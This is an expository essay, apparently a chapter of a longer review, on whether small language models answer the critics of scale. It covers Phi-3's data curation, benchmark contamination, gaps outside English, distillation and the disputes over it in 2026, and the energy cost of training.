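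Compute fell by less. The six-operations rule gives, for Phi-3-mini,

6 × 3.8 billion × 3.3 trillion ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 operations

Phi-3-mini has a forty-sixth of GPT-3's parameters, but Microsoft trained it on eleven times as many tokens, so its training took about a quarter as much compute as GPT-3's. The table compares Phi-3-mini with larger models and with the 7-billion-parameter model that Li's team trained.

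| Model | Year | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.2 × 10^23 | 43.9% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 | 67.6% |
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | over 60% |
| Li's 7B model | 2024 | 6.9 billion | 2.6 trillion | 1.1 × 10^23 | 64% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2024 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 66% |
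| Phi-3-mini | 2024 | 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10^22 | 68.8% |

Phi-3-mini, released two years after Chinchilla, needed about an eighth of its compute. If better methods cut the compute needed threefold each year, which is near the cautious end of the usual estimates, two years of progress would reduce it to a ninth. The saving is therefore in line with general progress, and carefully chosen data need not explain all of it. Unlike Chinchilla, Phi-3-mini had also been trained to answer in a chat.

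Bender had expected phones to push developers towards both smaller models and smaller datasets. Phones did encourage developers to build smaller models, but Phi-3-mini was trained on far more text than GPT-3.

Microsoft's developers also found that the best training text depends on the size of the model. They removed material such as the results of individual football matches to leave a small model more room for reasoning, though they thought the same material might be good for a leading model. When they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the same data, some scores rose much less from 7 to 14 billion parameters than from 3.8 to 7 billion. They took this as a sign that the mixture did not yet suit the larger model.

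The phi series has since grown to include larger models. The *Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B Technical Report* (2026) describes one that also handles images and has more than eleven times as many parameters as phi-1.

### Had the models seen the questions?

A high score means little if the answers were in the training text. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, investigated whether this had happened with GSM8K, the collection of school word problems on which GPT-4 had scored 92 percent. They paid people to write 1,205 new problems in the same style without using a language model, and did not publish them.

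A lower score on the new test could simply mean that its problems were harder, so the team measured how many problems people could solve in 15 minutes. They solved an average of 4.1 old problems and 4.4 new ones. The team also showed other people four old problems and one new one and asked them to pick out the new one. They chose correctly 22 percent of the time, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing.

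Nearly all the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems than on the old. The worst models of any family lost about 8 points, and Phi-2 lost 6. The leading models of the time lost almost nothing.

Phi's critics were therefore right that its scores were too high. But Phi-2 still solved more than half of the new problems, which it cannot have memorised. On this test, at least, it did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which has over 25 times as many parameters.

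Leaked questions probably explain only part of the inflation. If a model has memorised a test, it should assign a high probability to the exact wording of the questions. Zhang and colleagues found that models which did so tended to lose more points on the new test, but the correlation was only 0.36. They suspect that some developers collect training data resembling a benchmark, or release whichever version of a model scores best on it. Exercises written by another model could easily inflate scores in this way without containing any test questions.

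Developers have responded by searching their data for test questions. Gunasekar's team searched phi-1's exercises, and Li and colleagues checked their data against MMLU and published tools for finding overlaps with all 53 of their tests. These searches address copied questions but not text that merely resembles a test. We also can't tell from Zhang's new arithmetic problems whether Phi-3-mini's MMLU score was inflated.

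### The facts a small model leaves out

Phi-3-mini scored 64.0 percent on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, far below GPT-3.5's 85.8 percent. Its developers attributed this weakness to the model's size, since 3.8 billion parameters cannot store many facts.

Their own results suggest that the choice of text was also responsible. Phi-3-small and Mistral 7B both have about 7 billion parameters, and their strengths are reversed:

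| Test | Phi-3-small | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 75.7% | 61.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 89.6% | 46.4% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Phi-3-small did worse on trivia questions than Phi-3-mini, which is about half its size, so size alone can't explain the difference. A developer who removes football results from the training data to make room for reasoning should expect a model that is better at reasoning but worse at answering questions about football.

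Microsoft replied that a small model can look facts up. In the technical report, Phi-3-mini gets a question about the Winter Olympics wrong without web search and right with it. Search works well for plain factual questions, but less well when a person needs background knowledge to see what to search for or to notice that a result is wrong. It also requires a connection, so it isn't available when the model runs offline on a phone.

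### How far behind were small models in 2026?

Small models now seem to be only months behind the best models on some benchmarks. *When Smaller Models Win* (Rosenblat, 2026), an article republished by O'Reilly, describes models that fit on a single consumer graphics card if their parameters are stored less precisely. One of them, the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 27B, sometimes outranks the top models of a few months earlier. Kimi K3, one of the largest models whose size is public, has 2.5 trillion parameters, more than 90 times as many as Qwen 3.8 27B.

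How closely a small model matches a larger one depends heavily on the test. In Microsoft's own figures from 2024, Phi-3.5-mini, an updated Phi-3-mini, scored 69 percent on the MMLU exam, fairly close to the 77 percent scored by OpenAI's inexpensive GPT-4o-mini. On Arena Hard, which uses difficult requests of the kind people send to chatbots, it scored 37 to GPT-4o-mini's 75.

The meaning of "small" has also changed. A model with 27 billion parameters is seven times the size of Phi-3-mini and larger than Microsoft's T-NLG, which set the record for size in early 2020, before GPT-3.

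### Languages with little text

The ethics group wanted small models partly to provide technology for the languages that large models neglected, not to match large models on English exams. Carefully chosen data has so far helped much less with those languages than with the exams.

The datasets that produced the best results are largely English by design. Penedo's team first discarded every page that a program did not recognise as English. Phi-3-mini's developers also restricted the model mostly to English, which they described as another consequence of its small size. When they added text in other languages, its average score on translated versions of MMLU rose from 47.3 to 55.4 percent.

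That still left a large gap. The table gives each model's scores on the English exam and its translations, all from the *Phi-3 Technical Report*.

| Model | English MMLU | Translated MMLU | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 69.0% | 55.4% | 13.6 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.1% | 56.2% | 11.9 points |
| Mistral-Nemo 12B | 67.2% | 58.9% | 8.3 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.2% | 72.9% | 4.3 points |
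| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78.7% | 77.2% | 1.5 points |

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash are commercial models of unpublished size, so the comparison doesn't prove that size closes the gap. But the performance of all three small models dropped far more outside English than that of either commercial model.

Averages also hide the worst cases. *Translation as a Scalable Proxy for Multilingual Evaluation* (2026) lists results by language for Phi-4, a later Phi model with 14 billion parameters. The results include scores on Belebele, a multiple-choice reading test on which guessing gets 25 percent, and BLEU scores for translation.

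| Language | Belebele | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Arabic | 87% | 30.1 |
| Afrikaans | 78% | 31.7 |
| Albanian | 73% | 21.0 |
| Azerbaijani | 59% | 6.9 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 55% | 12.4 |
| Assamese | 53% | 4.2 |
| Amharic | 29% | 1.1 |

Phi-4 did little better than guessing at reading Amharic, a language that tens of millions of people speak. Its translations had a BLEU score of 1.1, which means they had almost nothing in common with the reference translations, even though BLEU scores are not strictly comparable between languages.

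The ethics paper itself cites mixed evidence, from the time of BERT, on whether a model built for one language does better than a general one. Google's multilingual BERT, which covered 104 languages, was compared with single-language models trained on similar amounts of text. It beat them in four languages with little text, at tasks such as finding names and analysing grammar. Another survey found single-language models generally ahead across 29 tasks, but their builders had adapted the design or collected more text in the language. Apparently, a general model can benefit from text in other languages when text is scarce, and a specialised one does better once there is enough.

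Developers can also adapt a small English model to another language. *Fietje* (2024) describes a Dutch model built by training Phi-2 further on 28 billion tokens of Dutch. Filtering also works outside English. *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025) reports an Arabic experiment with models of about a billion parameters. An educational filter kept 137 billion words, compared with 171 billion for a simpler filter, and the smaller collection gave the highest accuracy.

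Dutch and Arabic have billions of words to choose from, though. When a language has little text online, a filter has too little to select from, and someone has to collect or write the text first. That work is much closer to the curation the ethics group had in mind.

### What the filters throw away

Filters can also disadvantage people who speak a variety of English that people online treat as substandard. Penedo's team measured how well models trained on FineWeb, with and without its educational filter, predicted text from various sources. The model trained on the filtered data was generally worse at predicting tweets in African American English. It was also worse at predicting posts from 4chan and Gab, two forums known for abuse.

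*Data Caricatures* (2025) reports that African American Language is often under-represented and misrepresented in open training collections. It also cites earlier evidence that C4's list of forbidden words removes a disproportionate share of text in African American Language. So a filter that raises exam scores can leave a model worse at understanding some of the people the ethics group wanted to protect.

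FineWeb is nevertheless one of the better-documented datasets. Margaret Mitchell, who had worked on the ethics paper, is one of its authors. The team published the text, the code and the models from its experiments, along with an analysis of bias. In FineWeb-Edu, for example, "man" tends to appear with "king" and "woman" with "pregnancy".

Even so, reading all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb would take a person about 80,000 years. The FineWeb team documented how it chose the text and checked samples of it. This was less than the ethics group had asked for but far more than most companies provide. Li's team noted that the makers of Llama, Mistral and Gemma describe their training text only in broad terms, if at all. Two years later, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the origins of such data "often complex, layered, and opaque".

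### Small models for narrow tasks

The case for small models is strongest when they have only one job. Rosenblat collects several examples:

- LiteResearcher, with 4 billion parameters, beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some tests of searching for information.
- Another 4-billion-parameter model did better than the GPT-5 series in a few kinds of negotiation, such as agreeing on a salary.
- Terminus-4B runs commands on a computer on behalf of a larger model, which saves compute without making the larger model less capable.
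- The Docling models, which start at 258 million parameters, turn PDF files into text.

His most vivid example is chess. General chatbots have often made illegal moves, while Stockfish, a dedicated chess program, can beat any human player when running on an ordinary computer. But Stockfish is a search program rather than a small language model, so its success is better evidence for specialised software than for carefully chosen training text.

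These examples were picked to make a point, and developers have since released better general models than the ones that lost, but they still fit the earlier results. ALBERT beat GPT-3 on SuperGLUE after training on each task, and phi-1 beat far larger models at short Python problems. A general model uses most of its parameters for things that a particular task doesn't need.

Specialising a model has also become cheap. A method called LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones, which can be done on a consumer graphics card. A developer who already has a clear task and good examples may well do better this way than by paying for the largest model. A general model is more useful to a developer who is still working out what the task is, as Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla told Rosenblat.

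A specialised model can meet part of the ethics group's demand for accountability, since its developer can read and document a few thousand chosen examples. But the base model usually comes from another company, which trained it on trillions of tokens that the developer has never seen.

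## Do strong small models depend on large ones?

Phi-1 depended on two far larger models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, for much of its training text. Distillation uses a large model more directly, by training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a large one (the teacher). Critics of scale can point out that people can use the student without running the teacher, and advocates can point out that someone had to train the teacher first.

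### Matching the teacher's probabilities

If a training text reads "The cat sat on the mat", ordinary training makes "mat" more probable and every other word less so. The text doesn't show that "sofa" would have been a sensible ending and "moon" a strange one, but a trained model's probabilities contain this information. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean proposed training a smaller network to match those probabilities. In their example, a good network will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still many times more likely than mistaking it for a carrot.

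A network first computes a score for each word, then turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = e^(z_i/T) / Σ_j e^(z_j/T)

Here z_i is the score of word i, and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher with a vocabulary of three words gives "mat" a score of 5, "sofa" 3 and "moon" 0.

| Word | Score | T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mat | 5 | 87.6% | 69.0% | 49.1% |
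| sofa | 3 | 11.8% | 25.4% | 32.9% |
| moon | 0 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 18.0% |

Raising the temperature keeps the words in order but brings their probabilities closer together. The student uses the same temperature during training, and the software adjusts its parameters to reduce

loss = −T² × Σ p_i ln q_i

where p_i is the teacher's probability for word i and q_i the student's.

Two students could both give "mat" 70 percent at T = 1, while one gives "sofa" 25 percent and "moon" 5 percent and the other gives "sofa" 5 percent and "moon" 25 percent. Both have the same ordinary training loss, −ln 0.70, which is 0.36. The distillation loss is 0.49 for the first and 0.68 for the second.

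The temperature T controls how much the less likely words matter. When the software corrects the second student, it raises the score of "sofa" about 0.4 times as much as that of "mat" at T = 1, and about 0.7 times as much at T = 2. A higher temperature also makes all the corrections smaller, and the factor T² compensates for this.

Hinton and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test and a small one made 146, but the small one made only 74 when they trained it to match the large one's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. After they corrected its general bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6 percent of the threes in the test, because it had learned from the large network's probabilities which other digits looked a little like a 3.

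### DistilBERT

The best-known early use of distillation in language was DistilBERT, which Sanh, Debut and colleagues built at the company Hugging Face and described in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* (2019). One of their reasons for building it was the environmental impact of ever-larger models, for which they cited the same work by Strubell and Schwartz that the ethics group later used.

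DistilBERT was trained to imitate the smaller version of BERT, which has 110 million parameters. DistilBERT has half as many layers and 66 million parameters, which makes it 40 percent smaller, and it runs 60 percent faster. It averaged 77.0 on the GLUE language tests, 97 percent of the larger model's 79.5.

That average includes one large loss, on RTE, where a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy there fell from 69.3 to 59.9 percent. Guessing gets about 50 percent, so the student lost almost half of the teacher's margin over chance.

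Sanh and colleagues also copied every other layer of BERT into DistilBERT before training it to match BERT's probabilities. Starting from random parameters instead lowered its GLUE score by 3.7 points, slightly more than the 3.0 points lost by leaving out the probability matching. Training took about 90 hours on eight graphics processors, not counting Google's original training of BERT.

### Imitating ChatGPT

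A developer needs access to the teacher's probabilities to train a student to match them, and companies that sell access to a model often return only text. The developer can instead train the student on that text as if a person had written it. Each token then provides less information, because the text contains one word and not the probabilities of all the others. A large collection of text recovers some of this information, because the frequency of each word approximates its probability. If the teacher in the example finished the sentence a thousand times, about 876 copies would end in "mat" and 118 in "sofa".

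By early 2023 several groups had trained small open models on ChatGPT's answers and reported that they nearly equalled ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, tested this claim by training their own imitation models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens. At first they too were impressed, because crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

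Tests of knowledge gave a very different result. On Natural Questions, the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model scored 20 before the imitation training and 15 after it, while ChatGPT scored 31. The copies had mostly picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the original LLaMA did so too 13 percent of the time, and the most heavily trained copy 81 percent. One copy's explanation of a machine learning method was confident, well organised and completely wrong. The team also used GPT-4 as a judge, and its preferences were much the same as the crowd workers'.

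Imitation worked far better on a narrow task. The team had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers resembling those in Natural Questions, and training on these raised the 13-billion-parameter model's score to 27, closing more than half of the gap. For general ability, Gudibande and colleagues thought developers should build better base models instead, because a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, which used about a thousand times more data than imitation. But they had tried only fairly simple methods, and later teacher models included many more intermediate steps in their answers.

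### Copying a model that reasons

The Chinese company DeepSeek ran the most informative comparison between learning from a teacher model and learning without one. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters by reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and logic problems. The first version's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

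DeepSeek then used the finished model, R1, to prepare training examples for much smaller models. Those built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models learned from about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). To test whether the smaller models needed R1's help, DeepSeek took one of the same Qwen models, with 32 billion parameters, and trained it by reinforcement learning alone for more than 10,000 steps.

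| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Trained on R1's output |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The student scored higher on every test. Both models started from the same parameters, so the comparison is a good test of the two methods, but it doesn't count the resources used to make R1. DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning on smaller models, with 7 and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on the AIME. Their answers grew longer but became repetitive. Substantial gains appeared only when the team moved to models with 32 billion parameters or more.

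In another experiment in the same paper, however, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. It reached 22.3 percent on the AIME, compared with 9.3 percent for GPT-4o. Alibaba had released the original model in August 2024, before OpenAI's o1 came out, so DeepSeek could be confident that it had not learned from a reasoning model's working. A small model can evidently learn to reason without a teacher if it is already good enough at mathematics.

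The French company Mistral benefited much less than DeepSeek from using a larger model to train a smaller one. According to *Scale or Reason?* (2025), Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model averaged 60.71 after learning from a larger model's reasoning and 58.91 after reinforcement learning alone. DeepSeek's corresponding averages were 71.55 and 58.45. *Scale or Reason?* calls distillation a "necessary ingredient" for strong small models, but Mistral's gap of less than two points gives little support to that claim.

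When distillation works, it may need very little text. In *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025), R1 wrote one answer to each of 920 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and about 85 percent of the answers were correct. The researchers trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on all the answers, including the wrong ones. The resulting model could outperform versions trained by reinforcement learning on many more problems.

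This seems to contradict the ChatGPT study, where training on far more text did not improve general ability. The Qwen model had probably already learned the mathematics in pretraining, and training on R1's long answers taught it to use that mathematics. LLaMA had never learned many of the facts in Natural Questions, and more answers to other questions, however well written, could not supply them.

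### When a teacher is worth its cost

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, most of them at Apple, measured the benefit of a teacher during pretraining. They trained teachers and students of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, with the students matching the teachers' probabilities. A temperature of 1 worked best. Their formula for the student's loss, slightly abbreviated, is

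L_S = L_T + g × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

where L_T is the teacher's loss, N the student's number of parameters and D the number of tokens it learns from. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is compared with what the student could have achieved alone, and the other letters are fitted constants. The predictions were usually within about 1 percent of the measured losses.

The formula does not include the teacher's size, so a small teacher trained on a lot of text is as useful as a large one with the same loss. A better teacher can produce a worse student, because the teacher's probabilities are too hard for the student to match. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

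Whether distillation saves anything depends on who pays for the teacher. Suppose a developer wants a student with 3 billion parameters, trained on 1 trillion tokens, and uses a teacher of Chinchilla's size. By the usual rules of thumb, the work comes to:

| Step | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 6 × 3 billion × 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10^22 |
| Running the teacher on the student's text | 2 × 70 billion × 1 trillion | 1.4 × 10^23 |
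| Training the teacher | 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10^23 |

The total is about 41 times the computation needed for the student's own training. If the developer stored the teacher's probabilities and used them to train a hundred such students, each student's share of the teacher's computation would be 7.3 × 10^21 operations, less than half of what its own training takes.

Busbridge and colleagues found that a developer who has no teacher and wants only one model should always choose ordinary training. Distillation can be better if the teacher already exists or will have other uses, such as serving customers or training a family of students. Even then, it outperforms ordinary training only up to a certain amount of compute, which is higher for larger students.

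For predicting text, a teacher can save compute and data, but it doesn't give a small network abilities that ordinary training never could. The study measured only loss on English web pages, however, so it can't settle how much reasoning a small model could learn without a teacher. Earlier results on pretraining also conflict. Google, Nvidia and Apple got better models from distillation, while another group got worse ones.

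### How much text came from larger models

In Microsoft's phi-1 experiments, adding exercises written by GPT-3.5 raised scores the most. Selecting code by GPT-4's ratings helped more than adding textbooks written by GPT-3.5.

Using a large model to choose text also takes little computation. Llama 3 70B would have needed about 6 × 10^19 operations to rate 460,000 web pages for FineWeb-Edu, at a thousand tokens a page. That is 2 percent of the computation used to train one of the 1.71-billion-parameter networks in the same experiment. SmolLM2's developers could then reuse the filtered text without running the large model again.

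Even Li's 7-billion-parameter model had some help of this kind, because GPT-4 wrote many of the answers that Li's team used as examples of good text to train its filter.

Strong small models made without help from larger ones are hard to find. ALBERT is a clear example, though it beat GPT-3 only on tasks for which Schick and Schütze had trained it. Mistral's model and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned to reason without a teacher model, but larger models may have written or selected some of their earlier training text. Companies seldom disclose enough to rule this out. Developers who train only on web pages can't easily avoid text written by larger models either, since people post chatbots' answers online. By 2023, one website held about 90,000 conversations with ChatGPT.

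Large commercial models may also be distilled. Erdil thought in 2024 that OpenAI had probably distilled GPT-4o from a larger model, and that Anthropic had done the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### The disputes of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the results. Anthropic called distillation itself legitimate and noted that leading companies routinely distil their own models. It objected that competitors were getting Claude's abilities in a fraction of the time and cost, and without its safeguards.

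More accusations followed. In June, in a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it knew of. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, calling the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". At the end of September, OpenAI alleged that Moonshot had distilled models on a wide scale, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) in Semafor.

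The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest claim that month in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They named six companies and described distillation as the core of their development strategy, "not merely a supplement". They also called DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure left out the cost of data taken from other companies' models. Busbridge and colleagues had studied the same accounting problem.

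China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms.

The agencies' case against DeepSeek has inconsistent dates. They say DeepSeek took data from 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 for R1 and its V3 model. But DeepSeek first released R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed, and two of them, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out after mid-2025. Data from models released after R1 could have improved later versions, but it can't explain the original R1.

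Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (2026). In a report the same month, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models.

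The evidence that distillation happened is much stronger than the evidence of how much it contributed. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges, 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen models to reason, so they could easily have made a large difference after pretraining. But they are far too few to replace pretraining. At a thousand tokens each, the answers would total 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the text Meta used to train Llama 3. Measuring the total effect would require training the same model with and without the American data, and nobody has published such a comparison.

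The disputed models are themselves large. The agencies say that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3, and both Kimi models have at least a trillion parameters. Moonshot may have saved a great deal on research and training data, but it still had to train very large networks.

### Do small models vindicate the critics or the scalers?

Small models do address one of the ethics group's concerns. A hospital or university can run a 32-billion-parameter model on its own machines, and each answer takes far less computation than one from a model the size of GPT-4. DeepSeek gave lower energy use as a reason for releasing its small models.

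Bender and colleagues objected in 2021 that distilled models still depended on large ones, and they were right about most of the small models that followed. Distillation also makes accountability harder. A developer can read all the text that a large "teacher" model generated to train a small "student" model, but cannot trace why the teacher generated it if the teacher's own training text is secret. Busbridge and colleagues warn that a student will inherit its teacher's biases even when the rest of its training data is unbiased. Desirable behavior can also carry over. Gudibande and colleagues found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT produced less toxic text than the models they started from.

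The history fits Branwen's expectation that developers would build large models first and make them efficient afterwards. It is weaker support for the idea that the teacher's size was what mattered. R1 has the same number of parameters as the model DeepSeek started from, which had scored only 15.6 percent on the AIME. Reinforcement learning produced most of what R1's students learned from it. Size still played a part, since DeepSeek could not get that training to work on its smaller general models.

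The evidence does not support the strongest form of the scaling argument, that good small models are impossible without large ones. Mistral's model came within two points of its distilled counterpart, and in Busbridge's experiments ordinary training caught up with distillation when given enough compute. But large models have made good small ones much cheaper and probably brought them about years earlier.

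Developers can make that saving only if they can get a suitable teacher. Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to use Claude for this purpose, and the American agencies advise companies to detect suspected distillers and subtly alter the answers sent to them. But DeepSeek released R1 under a licence that lets anyone use it, so a university that could never afford to train such a model can still use R1 as a teacher. Even an available teacher is little help with many of the languages that concerned the ethics group, because a model that is weak in a language can't produce good training text in it.

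## Did the costs grow as the critics warned?

Distillation and other improvements have made each answer from a language model cheaper, but the world's data centres used 17 percent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Branwen had expected large models to be expensive only temporarily, because engineers would make them efficient once they existed. The ethics group had worried about total costs, which can grow even if every model gets cheaper to run.

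### The estimates behind the ethics argument

The ethics paper relied on *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019), by Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum. They ran several language models for up to a day each on one to three graphics processors and measured the power used. They multiplied each model's power use by the training time its builders had reported, then by 1.58 to cover cooling and other overheads in an average data centre.

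Strubell and colleagues estimated that training BERT emitted roughly as much carbon dioxide as one passenger's flight across the United States. Their much-repeated estimate of 284 tonnes, about as much as five cars emit over their lifetimes, including fuel, was for a neural architecture search, which automatically looked for a better translation model.

They also added up the cost of developing one of their own models, which analyses the grammar of sentences. Training it once would cost at most $175 in rented computing, but they had run 4,789 training jobs in six months, which would have cost between $103,000 and $350,000. Reports that count only the final run therefore leave out most of the expense.

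Schwartz, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Green AI*, summed up the problem in a formula:

cost of a result ∝ E × D × H

"Green AI" described the cost of a result as proportional to E × D × H, where E is the cost of processing one example, D is the size of the training dataset, and H is the number of experiments needed to settle the model's design. Researchers were increasing all three. The paper asked them to publish a "price tag" for each model and the number of arithmetic operations behind each result, so that others could try to reduce these figures. It described research using enormous amounts of computing as valuable but too dominant.

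### Google's corrections

Jeff Dean had complained that the ethics paper ignored recent gains in efficiency. In April 2021, a month after that paper was presented, he and other researchers published *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez et al., 2021). Using Google's records of the architecture search, they found that it had emitted 3.2 tonnes, an 88th of the earlier estimate. Strubell and colleagues' estimate was 18.7 times too high because they had assumed that the program trained full-size networks, when it tried out designs on a smaller task. Google's more efficient chips and data centres explain the remaining factor of about five.

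Patterson's group called the mistake understandable, because the paper describing the search did not make it obvious that the search used a smaller task and gave no figures for energy or emissions. Google used the resulting design for a chatbot called Meena, and the emissions saved in training Meena were 15 times those of the search.

For GPT-3, OpenAI supplied measurements. Training ran for 14.8 days, or 355 hours, on 10,000 processors that drew an average of 330 watts each, with another 10 percent for overheads:

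10,000 × 0.33 kilowatts × 355 hours × 1.10 ≈ 1,290 megawatt-hours

Patterson and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 used 1,287 megawatt-hours and emitted 552 tonnes of carbon dioxide, about as much as three round trips by a full passenger jet between San Francisco and New York. The 284-tonne estimate was far too high for the architecture search it described, but GPT-3, the kind of model that worried the ethics group, emitted almost twice that amount.

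Outside estimates could also be too low. *Carbontracker* (2020) put GPT-3's training at about 189 megawatt-hours, less than a sixth of the later figure, mainly because it assumed that the processors always ran at top speed, when in practice they averaged about a fifth of that.

The table compares these training runs with two later ones, which come up below. It leaves out emissions from manufacturing the hardware.

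| Training | Electricity (megawatt-hours) | Carbon dioxide (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 1.5 | 0.65 |
| Architecture search, 2019 estimate | 656 | 284 |
| Architecture search, Google's figure | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| GPT-3 | 1,287 | 552 |
| GLaM (Google) | about 460 | about 40 |
| GPT-4, outside estimate | 32,800 | 12,200 |

### The forecast that training emissions would shrink

A year later the same group made a forecast. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, recommended four practices and estimated how much each would help:

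- More efficient model designs cut computation by a factor of 5 to 10.
- Chips built for machine learning do 2 to 5 times as much work for the same energy.
- Large cloud data centres use 1.4 to 2 times less energy than a company's own machine room.
- Choosing a place with clean electricity cuts emissions by a factor of 5 to 10.

Google's GLaM is an example of all these practices. It is a mixture-of-experts model with seven times as many parameters as GPT-3, but it uses at most 95 billion of them for each token. It was more accurate than GPT-3, whose training took 2.8 times as much energy and emitted 14 times as much carbon dioxide. The group predicted that if everyone adopted these practices, total emissions from training would level off and then fall before the end of the decade.

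They also reported that machine learning had used between 10 and 15 percent of Google's energy in a sample week in each of 2019, 2020 and 2021. They took the steady share as evidence that its energy use was not skyrocketing. But Google's total consumption rose from 12.2 terawatt-hours in 2019 to 15.4 in 2020, so at a constant share, machine learning would have used 26 percent more energy in 2020.

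An early check on the critics' forecast was inconclusive. *Counting Carbon* (2023) examined 95 models from nine years and found no consistent rise in emissions for each task. Emissions from translation models peaked in 2019.

Later evidence went against the forecast. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2025), in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising*, estimated the training energy of 234 prominent models and found that it grew exponentially from 2013 to 2025. They put GPT-4 at 32.8 gigawatt-hours, 25 times as much as GPT-3. Since GPT-4 took more than 60 times as much compute, each operation needed about 40 percent as much energy. Chips had improved as Patterson's group expected, but developers used them for much larger training runs. Emissions kept rising even when Morand and colleagues assumed that electricity had become 25 percent cleaner every year since 2019.

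Their figures are rough. They estimated 220 tonnes for the open model BLOOM, compared with a published figure of 50 to 80. They also studied individual models, whereas Patterson's group had predicted the total for all training. That prediction runs to 2030 and depended on everyone following the advice, so it has not strictly failed, but there is no sign of the plateau.

The energy used by individual training runs may now be growing more slowly. It rose 25-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations. At GPT-4's energy per operation, that would use at most about 160 gigawatt-hours, no more than five times GPT-4's total, and newer chips use less energy per operation.

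Schwartz's team and Patterson's group at Google both wanted researchers to publish such figures themselves. Schwartz's team proposed counting operations, but Patterson's group objected that this is misleading, because fetching a number from memory takes about 6,000 times as much energy as doing arithmetic with it. The companies have published little about either operations or energy use, and in 2026 the International Energy Agency (IEA) was still asking them for more systematic disclosure.

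### Cheaper answers and a higher total

According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. If simple AI answers replaced every conventional web search, they would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year, under 1 percent of what data centres use. Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the agency, says that today's data centres have enough electricity to generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read.

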